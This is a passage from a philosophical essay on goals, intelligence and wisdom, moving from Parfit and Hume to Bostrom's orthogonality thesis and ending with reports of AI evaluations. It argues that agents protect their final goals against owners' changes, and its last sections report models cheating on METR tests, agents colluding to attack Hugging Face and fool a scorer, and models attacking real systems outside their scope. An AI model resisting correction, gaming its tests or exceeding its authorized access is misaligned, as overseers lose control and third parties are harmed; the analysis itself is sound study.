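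Humeans have two further answers. Donald Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that they need not tell anyone how to act unconditionally. They evaluate actions by the person's own concerns, and by that standard the burglar has made a mistake. Stephen Finlay goes further in *Against All Reason?*. He argues that a genuine requirement must be one that people can reasonably be expected to follow and are able to break, and he finds no version of the requirement to take the means to one's ends that passes both tests. If there is no such requirement, Korsgaard cannot use it to show that there are others.

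Her argument also does not affect the definition of intelligence as goal attainment, because a burglar can be good at burglary whether or not he has any reason to steal.

### Future Tuesdays

If the collapse argument is sound, every mistake in choosing a goal is a failure to serve some further goal. Parfit imagined a man who seems to make a different kind of mistake. The man cares about pain and pleasure in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

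Hume could not call this preference unreasonable, since the man has no false beliefs and acts effectively to get what he wants. Parfit thinks the man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

Parfit does not think every odd desire is irrational. He sees nothing irrational in liking or hating cold showers, and he calls Thomas Nagel's example of someone who simply likes the idea of parsley on the moon "an excellent whim". He objects to preferences that draw an arbitrary line between things that are equally good or bad. One man might give generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile beyond. Another might care half as much about anything more than a year away, and so prefer three weeks of pain in 13 months to two weeks in 11 months.

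A Humean could reply that the man will regret his choice on Tuesday, so he fails by the standard of his own later desires. But he doesn't care about those desires when he books the operation. Saying that he should care places a requirement on his goals, which Hume said reason could not do.

Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Richard Chappell summarizes and answers her argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street imagines a man called Indy who, when Tuesday comes, feels detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might stay calm on hot coals. She argues that his preference no longer seems crazy if we picture him in detail.

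Chappell replies that Indy may be avoiding suffering like everyone else, because pain on Tuesdays doesn't make him suffer. To test this, Chappell gives Indy a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday that a machine makes him believe is a Wednesday and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, his preference seems as irrational as that of the man in Parfit's original example.

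A Humean can still say that this preference is only strange, and that we condemn it because we don't share it. Parfit has no proof against this and relies on the judgment that "because it is a Tuesday" is no reason to prefer agony. That judgment seems right, and it is hard to believe that the preference is merely unusual.

It is less clear how many real preferences the same objection rules out. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) discusses a man called Proximus, who postpones pain even when this makes it worse. The obvious objection is that pain is no less painful for coming later. But it is also no less painful for being someone else's, so a purely self-interested person cannot use this objection without condemning himself too.

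In another of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in a hospital and doesn't know whether he had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday and has forgotten it, or will have one hour of it today. Most of us would hope for the ten hours yesterday, although that means preferring a life with more pain, and few would call this irrational.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says that perhaps few actual desires are irrational in the sense of aiming at something not worth wanting at all. He also writes that having no concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". His example shows at most that reason can rule out some final goals. Many bad goals may remain, so the example alone does not refute the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.

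### What a fully informed self would want

Some philosophers have tried to explain how people can be wrong about their goals without appealing to a standard beyond desire. Peter Railton proposed in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. Elsewhere he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so they are good for him even though he doesn't want them.

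The informed self acts as an adviser, and its advice may differ from what it would do itself. Michael Smith, who gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), illustrates this with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A perfectly rational person would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player would probably hit his opponent if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave.

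These accounts fit the distinction between having a reason and being rational. In an example from Parfit (2001), a hotel guest falsely believes that the hotel is on fire. Jumping into the canal may be rational for the guest, who nevertheless has no reason to jump. The teacher's retirement plan can likewise be rational given her beliefs and still be bad, because she doesn't know how lonely the seaside is in winter.

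Humeans can also take a modest theory of wisdom from Railton's account, on which wisdom is skill at wanting what one's informed self would want one to want. This theory is compatible with the collapse argument because its standard still consists of desires, though the desires of an improved version of the person.

Parfit's Tuesday man is a problem for such accounts because he already knows all the facts. A defender could define "thinking clearly" so that nobody who thinks clearly would have his preference, but Parfit answers that whoever writes this definition must first decide which desires are irrational, which is what the definition was supposed to settle. A defender could instead predict that people who think clearly never in fact have such desires. That prediction is hard to verify, and if such desires are irrational in themselves, a complete theory should include that claim.

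Smith's answer is better than a bare prediction because his ideal person also makes her desires more coherent and unified. She would presumably drop an exception for Tuesdays that nothing else in her outlook supports. Smith also expected all fully rational people to come to agree about what to want in given circumstances. If he is right, reason does select final goals. But coherence alone doesn't obviously lead to agreement, since a miser and a philanthropist may each have perfectly coherent desires.

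### Choices that change the chooser

Suppose the teacher considers spending her retirement as a foster parent. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach us things we couldn't have learned otherwise and change what we care about most. Her main examples are having a child and the fictional case of becoming a vampire. Fostering may be like this for the teacher, since she can't fully imagine it beforehand and it may give her new priorities.

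Even if she could predict how each life would go, she would still have to decide whose preferences should count. Suppose she could rate three futures out of ten:

| Future | Rated by her present preferences | Rated by the preferences that future would give her |
|---|---|---|
| Traveling | 7 | 8 |
| Fostering | 4 | 9 |
| Taking a drug that makes her love staring at a wall | 0 | 10 |

She now prefers traveling. If she goes by the preferences she would have later, fostering beats traveling, but the drug beats both. Most people would reject the drug but take the foster parent's later satisfaction seriously, which suggests that they also judge which changes of preference are improvements.

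Asking what a fully informed self would want doesn't obviously help. That self would need to experience fostering to know what it is like, and the experience may change what she wants. In a related objection, David Sobel argued in 1994 that some lives depend on ignorance of other lives, such as the life of an Amish person who has no idea what else the world has to offer. Nobody could know what that life is like while also knowing every alternative.

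Paul proposes that the teacher ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become, since she can answer that with her present preferences. But curiosity seems a poor guide when the discovery may be awful, and it is little help in working out what she owes the child. She could also ask experienced foster parents whether they are glad they did it. Paul accepts such evidence but worries that a person who relied on it alone would leave her own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life.

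Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to treating such changes as a single choice between two fixed selves. People usually grow into a new value. Someone may take a music class because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. She can't say exactly why it is worth hearing until she appreciates it, so she acts on a reason she knows is incomplete, which Callard calls a "proleptic" reason. The teacher could begin by looking after foster children for an occasional weekend and gradually come to care about fostering in a way she now only glimpses. If Callard is right, the teacher would be improving by a standard that is not yet one of her goals.

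A Humean will look for an existing desire behind each step, such as curiosity, affection for a particular child or the wish to be a certain kind of person, and will nearly always find one. But that desire may not explain what counts as success. If the music student wanted only to be someone who enjoys opera, a drug that made her enjoy it would be as good as learning to listen. But she would probably feel that the drug had not given her what she was seeking.

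Calling this process learning, however, assumes there is something of value to discover. A recruit to a cult may also start with a faint sense of something important, work hard to see it more clearly, and end up sure that he was right. He may have gone through much the same steps as the music student, though only the student has learned what is worth caring about.

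## Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

Greater intelligence might sometimes lead to better goals, for example by helping a recruit see through a cult. If it always did, one could make an agent wise just by making it intelligent enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom denied that it always does in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The name comes from the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible.

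Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows a few exceptions to his thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, and Bostrom does not claim that designers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked.

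### What the definition settles

Much of the thesis follows from the definition, because the concept of skill at attaining goals does not require the goals to be worthwhile. If the hospital manager reversed her test for a good plan, the same search would find plans that make the waiting list longer. Similarly, AIXI's "twin sister" needs all of AIXI's skill at prediction to get as little reward as possible.

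The definition also lets Bostrom avoid several disputes about reason. Parfit may be right that it is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays, but someone who lacks this concern could still be excellent at predicting and planning. Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at means-ends reasoning and lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts.

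Defining intelligence as efficient goal attainment doesn't settle whether greater intelligence brings better goals. Suppose nobody can predict people very well without understanding why they hate cruelty, and nobody can understand this without coming to hate cruelty too. Extremely intelligent agents would then all hate cruelty, even though the definition doesn't mention it. To defend the thesis that high intelligence is compatible with bad goals, one has to argue that minds don't work this way, or at least that some possible minds don't.

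Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would follow from Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, Bostrom suggests, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. The first suggestion is the most convincing, because some people are like this. A good confidence trickster understands trust very well and uses that understanding to rob people. Such cases make the thesis plausible for human levels of intelligence, but they are weaker evidence about far more intelligent minds.

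Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't tell us how likely bad goals are. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people confuse three claims:

- An intelligent AI will not necessarily be benign.
- There is a substantial chance that it will not be.
- There is almost no relationship between intelligence and motives, so we are extremely unlikely to get an AI with goals like ours.

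Bostrom's argument supports only the first claim. The other two depend on how developers actually build and train AI systems.

### The charge of equivocation

The orthogonality thesis is best known as a premise in an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
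2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion follows only if both premises use the word in the same sense.

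People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons. If both premises are about general intelligence, an intellect that far exceeds ours in virtually every domain should be able to do so too. Müller and Cannon conclude that the second premise would then need substantial new arguments.

Suppose instead that both are about instrumental intelligence. A chess program can beat every human with no information about the world beyond the board, so it is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program that realizes it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They ask why a program capable of that thought could not also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Any line between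 the thoughts it can have and those it can't seems arbitrary to them.

They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

But the general gives up the battle in order to win the war, and she never questions that aim. She revises only an instrumental goal, as the Go program does when it turns from the board to the bank. An agent can therefore take a very wide view of its situation without judging its final goal by any other standard. The argument for AI risk has to assume only that a superintelligent machine might not improve its final goal by thinking about it, not that the machine is unable to think about it.

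Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. They object to one argument for existential risk and allow that there may be a better one.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to their paper in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. Even if every aspect of intelligence does serve some goal, it doesn't follow that all intelligence consists in serving goals one already has. The teacher used her intelligence to work out what a good retirement would be, and none of her goals was definite enough to settle that in advance.

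He has a better argument about what reflection would lead to. A superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might be prompted to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would judge each option by the number of paperclips that would result. Keeping its goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so intelligent reflection would lead the machine to keep it.

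This argument relies on the second premise of the collapse argument, that any standard for choosing goals is itself a further goal, and that premise is not always true. Häggström's conclusion therefore holds for a machine that makes every decision by counting paperclips, including the decision whether to keep that goal, but not necessarily for every intelligent agent. The orthogonality thesis requires only that such a machine is possible.

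Häggström admits that his case for this possibility is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip-maximizing machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. This answer assumes that stable final goals are possible at high intelligence, which is part of what he set out to defend.

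Häggström is less convincing about moral beliefs. Müller and Cannon's Go program might consider the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström says that for this program, "better" means winning more games, so the thought is false and a superintelligent program would reject it. But a program that understands people would know that they mean something else by "better". It could agree that breaking a promise is wrong in their sense and still break it. Häggström makes a similar point himself when he says that the program may see that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and not care, because it cares only about Go.

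For moral knowledge to change the program's goal, objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and any such agent that knew them would have to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but cannot rule it out. If it holds, the paperclip machine would probably abandon its goal for a better one, but humans might still not survive. In a later book, Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that acted on this morality might replace us with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than human brains can.

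### Why an agent protects its goal

Häggström's machine kept its goal because changing it would have led to fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks that agents with almost any final goal have a similar reason to keep it, which he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future, because it will then still be acting to achieve it. It therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to the goal.

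Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make a million a year for ten years, and after the first year its owner offers to replace that goal with preserving ecosystems. Accepting would leave one million paperclips, while refusing would leave ten million. That difference is enough for the machine to refuse, without any fear of change or pride in its work, because the value of ecosystems doesn't enter into the comparison. People can reason in the same way. A teacher might refuse a drug that would make her love staring at a wall, even though she would be delighted with her life after taking it.

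The argument applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent should drop an instrumental goal as soon as it stops being useful, just as the hospital manager should stop shortening the list if doing so no longer gets people treated. The argument also applies only if the agent judges the future by its present goal. If it wanted only to satisfy whatever goals it had later, it would have a reason to adopt very easy ones, such as the stone's goal of lying still.

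More intelligence can make a bad goal harder to change, because an agent that predicts better is better at noticing when a proposed change would threaten its current goals.

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent nevertheless has reason to change a final goal:

- Other agents can see its goals, and will make a valuable deal with it only if keeping its promises becomes one of its final goals.
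- Others care what its goals are, and it can benefit by pleasing them.
- It already has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal is costly to store and will almost certainly never affect a decision.

Häggström gives an extreme example of the second situation. A more powerful machine kidnaps the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip machine refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

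The machine gets a better goal only because its kidnapper happened to care about ecosystems. It would have switched to making thumbtacks if the kidnapper had demanded that. The machine also has to trust the kidnapper to spare the heap, because once its goal has changed, it will no longer care whether the heap survives. Häggström notes that the threat seems not to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice meant partly to protect agents from blackmail.

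Humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Bostrom suggests that this may be because we don't know exactly what our goals are, so we want our beliefs about them to improve as we learn about ourselves. We also change the goals themselves. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Perhaps she already wanted to be the kind of person who loves someone that way. If so, the third situation in the list describes her, and her new goal is good partly because her earlier goal was good.

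### Chang's case for a separate wisdom

If intelligent agents tend to protect their goals, the job of questioning those goals could be given to something else, as Chang (2026) proposes for AI systems in *Architectural Wisdom*. He describes intelligence as accepting a goal and optimizing within it, and wisdom as asking whether the goal should be optimized at all. In his example, a coding agent told to clean up a project's repository of files deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang says the agent was intelligent enough to carry out the instruction but lacked the wisdom to know what it should not destroy.

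Chang defends the distinction against what he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system does. On this view, a truly intelligent agent looks far ahead, considers the people it affects and avoids irreversible losses, because all of this affects how well it can achieve any goal. It needs more computing power and better data, but no separate wisdom. Chang makes four arguments against the thesis.

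He first argues that more optimization can't give a system the authority to question its objective as long as the objective stays fixed. This is true, but his opponents can deny that a highly intelligent system must have a fixed objective. To assume that it must, he has to assume that intelligence only accepts goals.

Chang's second argument is that if intelligence implied wisdom, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be false, and it isn't. The logic is valid, but the thesis is easy to defend only if "intelligence" means instrumental skill. Someone who uses the word more broadly, to include questioning goals, will say that the thesis is false in that sense. To answer, Chang would have to show that questioning goals is not part of intelligence, which is the conclusion he wants to prove. Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation is more effective against this argument than against the argument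 for AI risk.

Much of the intelligence-completeness thesis is also compatible with orthogonality. The paperclip machine could plan centuries ahead, predict how people will react and avoid destroying iron it can't replace, and it would do all this to make paperclips, as the thesis implies. But it would consider people only as obstacles or helpers, whereas Chang wants a wise system to give weight to the consequences for them. If orthogonality is true, intelligence can produce foresight without guaranteeing concern for people. That is a good reason to separate intelligence from good final goals, but not from everything Chang calls wisdom.

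Chang's third argument is that intelligence and wisdom do not always occur together in actual cases. One of his cases is the coding agent, but it may just have misunderstood what its user wanted, which is a failure of goal inference. Another is a patient who takes painkillers for a back injury and so never treats the cause. If she wants to be healthy, this is a bad plan for a goal she already has. Chang also argues that wisdom can exist without continuous thought, as when Odysseus has himself tied to the mast before he hears the Sirens. But the wisdom was in Odysseus's decision and not in the rope, just as the hospital's stored plan is not itself intelligent.

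Finally, Chang points out that language models still have failures such as telling users what they want to hear, even though they have become far more capable. This is evidence that the progress so far has not been enough, but it doesn't show that the models lack a capacity separate from intelligence. They could also be failing because they lack the kind of intelligence that would prevent these failures.

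As a remedy, he proposes a governing layer above the part of the system that makes plans. Before the system acts, the layer changes the system's objective to account for how long the consequences last, whom they affect and which losses nobody can undo. It then checks whether the action is morally admissible, and handles conflicts by revising the objective, taking a reversible step, asking for human judgment or refusing. A separate channel lets people revise the layer's rules. For the coding agent, such a layer might forbid deleting any file without a backup.

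The layer could be useful even if Chang's arguments that wisdom is separate from intelligence fail. But people would still choose the standards by which it judges goals, and Chang says that it cannot replace human moral agency. The argument about goal preservation also applies here, because if the planning part judges the future by its current objective, it has a reason to resist when people use the channel to change that objective. Chang wants the layer to be corrigible (open to correction), but his paper contains no formulas for the layer's measures and no experiments, so it can't show that the layer would stay corrigible.

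### Intelligence and wise reasoning in people

One can at least check whether more intelligent people tend to be wiser. In *A route to well-being*, Grossmann and colleagues (2013) studied a random sample of Americans, 241 people according to the blog post *Wisdom is associated with well-being* (2016). Those who reasoned more wisely about social conflicts were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. The links with well-being held after the researchers controlled for social and economic circumstances, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence was not associated with well-being.

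This result compares how intelligence and wisdom each relate to well-being, so it doesn't show how they relate to each other, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they are unrelated. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017) describes a sample in which researchers measured both. Grossmann had recruited people at random from a telephone directory in Washtenaw County, Michigan, and 199 completed both sets of tests. The intelligence tests covered vocabulary, comprehension, memory for digits and speed of processing. To measure wise reasoning, interviewers asked people to read letters to an advice columnist about conflicts between siblings, friends or spouses, and to discuss how the conflicts might develop.

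Among the Americans Grossmann interviewed, those who reasoned more wisely tended to have larger vocabularies (a standardized coefficient of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship), but wise reasoning had almost no relationship with memory for digits (0.01). Wiser reasoners also tended to process information more slowly (−0.25), which Grossmann attributed to age, since older people were slower. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, a 2018 review by Grossmann and Brienza, describes the relationship between wise reasoning and standard measures of intelligence as weak but positive.

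The relationship also depends on the test of wisdom. *How to measure wisdom* (2013) compared several tests, including the Berlin test and three questionnaires in which people describe themselves. The correlations with two tests of mental ability were:

| Test of wisdom | Inductive reasoning | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 0.22 | 0.14 |
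| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Berlin test | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.22, means that reasoning ability accounts for only about 5% of the differences in wisdom scores. One reason may be that the tests are imprecise. Grossmann and Brienza report that how wisely someone reasons varies from day to day at least as much as it varies between people. A single interview may therefore misjudge how wisely someone usually reasons, which would make any real connection with intelligence look weaker.

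The tests also measure only part of wisdom. Grossmann and Brienza say they use a narrow definition that covers only how people reason. Someone could reason well when reading a stranger's letter and badly in his own family. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* describes a distinction between general wisdom, about life and people, and personal wisdom, about oneself and one's own life.

It is even harder to tell from the scores whether people choose good goals. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six measures of wisdom with people's stated values. Two measures had five or six significant correlations with particular values, one had a single correlation, and three had none. People who scored higher on the first two tended to care more about others' welfare, but a high score on most wisdom tests reveals little about what a person wants.

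The human evidence therefore suggests that intelligence does not reliably bring wise reasoning, but it hardly tests whether intelligence brings better final goals. It also can't settle the orthogonality thesis, which covers all possible minds. Bostrom argues that human minds form a small cluster among these, and that even two people with very different personalities have similar minds. A weak correlation between intelligence and goals in humans therefore doesn't show that the two are independent in other kinds of minds. Nor would a strong correlation refute the thesis, because a highly intelligent paperclip machine might still be possible even if every highly intelligent human were kind.

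## What tests of advanced AI systems show about attaining and choosing goals

A capability test sets a goal in advance and scores how well a system attains it. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can work out how to win the games, but not what it would pursue if nobody had told it to win. Tests of programming, mathematics or hacking have the same limit. They reveal something about a system's own priorities mostly by accident, when it gets a good score in a way the testers did not want.

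### One model, three time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out, this is not how long the system itself runs.

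In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depends on what one does with these runs:

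| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The rule for counting cheating can change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves 30 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the horizon is shorter than 20 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves 30 successes in 60, which puts the horizon at 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours.

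Sol's behavior was the same under all three rules, and only the goal METR compared it with changed. The relevant figure is 270 hours if the goal is to pass by any means, and 11.3 hours if the goal is to solve the task within the rules. Under the first goal, the cheating may even have been the most intelligent part of Sol's performance, just as removing names was the hospital manager's most efficient way to shorten the waiting list.

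Leaving out the cheating runs is meant to estimate how well Sol would do at the honest goal if it never cheated. It assumes that Sol would have solved those tasks as often as the others. That probably overstates Sol's ability, because cheating helps a model most on tasks it can't solve honestly. But METR's usual rule may understate it, since Sol may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved honestly. If METR caught all the cheating, Sol's honest ability plausibly lies between the two estimates.

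METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and without the cheating runs METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

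None of this shows why Sol cheated. METR notes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model told to "make the program pass the tests" might reasonably treat passing them as the whole goal.

### Bad goal, misread goal or poor judgment

The hospital manager might strike patients who still need care off the list for different reasons, and the list would get shorter by the same amount in each case. She may care only about the published number, in which case her goal is bad. She may have misread the goal and believe that the government wants a shorter list by any means. Or she may want patients to get care and understand her instructions, but show poor judgment by persuading herself under pressure that these patients have probably gone elsewhere.

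An experimenter could tell these three cases apart by changing the manager's situation, much as Kenton and colleagues would change the ice under their mouse. A clearer instruction should stop the manager who misread the goal. It won't stop the manager who cares only about the number, but she should stop removing names once removals no longer count toward it. The manager who judges badly may keep removing them even though she knows the rules and has the patients' files. If a colleague under no pressure reads the same files and concludes that the patients are still waiting, the manager is probably weighing the evidence badly.

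The three faults can occur together. They also call for different remedies, so it matters which one explains a system's behavior.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

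Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn more about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers. Many of the agents on the message board had received impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended.

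Misunderstanding the goal explains little of this behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents misunderstood how the scorer worked, but not its purpose. They thought the testers cared how an agent reached its answer, and they tried to make their work look legitimate.

The remaining explanations are harder to separate. A commenter under Cotra's post doubts that the agents were going rogue, and suggests that they were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information helped with this. On this reading, the agents had the assigned goal but went wrong in what they were prepared to do for it. However, an agent with an impossible task could still get only a passing score, so by then it was pursuing the score instead of what the score was supposed to measure.

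Some agents seem to have cared about more than their own scores. They ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help "peers", a trait that people usually admire. According to *Brief independent investigation*, one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, so an agent inside the group could reach that conclusion and act on it.

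Further runs could help narrow down the agents' goals. If agents with solvable tasks ignored the scorer, that would suggest they pursue a passing score only as a last resort, not as a goal from the start. Helping one another would look like a separate goal if agents still did it when no one's score was at stake.

### Attacks nobody asked for

A single unplanned incident can't show how often a model would behave this way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the rate in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which a language model simulated the whole environment, so the tested model's actions couldn't affect anyone. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity. It asked each model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, then recorded whether the model attacked software outside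 the exercise.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

These rates depend on both willingness and ability. They don't count failed attempts to attack, so part of the gap between Astra and the older models may be due to skill. Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability would help separate the two. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned activity.

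AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on outside targets. The clearer wording should have stopped these attacks entirely if Astra had only misread the goal.

Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A system that cared only about the exercise would have little reason to ask. Astra behaved more as if it wanted to be able to say it had permission, without looking closely at whether it did.

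OpenAI reports nearly the opposite ranking. It found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. Both findings can be true because most programming tasks have a legitimate solution, so a model that respects limits whenever it can succeed within them will do well. A hacking exercise that goes badly tests whether the model respects limits even if that means failing.

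Both also have the weakness that a model may notice it is being tested. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. If Astra thought the targets were imaginary, attacking them was not obviously wrong, and the rate is weak evidence of what it would do to real ones.

### Replaying the decision

Anthropic faced the same question after its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

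For the new assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from particular points in the recorded runs and, in some of these replays, changed the evidence in front of them. It studied three models closely:

| Model | What went wrong in its reasoning | How it responded to other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew that the target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it | Attacked much less often after hints that nobody had authorized the attack |
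| An internal research model | Took the real internet for a complete replica | Stopped when it realized its mistake, but kept attacking in most replays |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation, against strong evidence | Hardly changed when the evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous |

Opus 4.7 seems to have misread its goal, and carelessness made this worse, since it almost never checked its assumption. That explanation does not seem to fit Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. They are like the colleague who reads the patients' files without any pressure to shorten the list. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when that would have meant giving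 up.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It found a second fault, recklessness, by which it means continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

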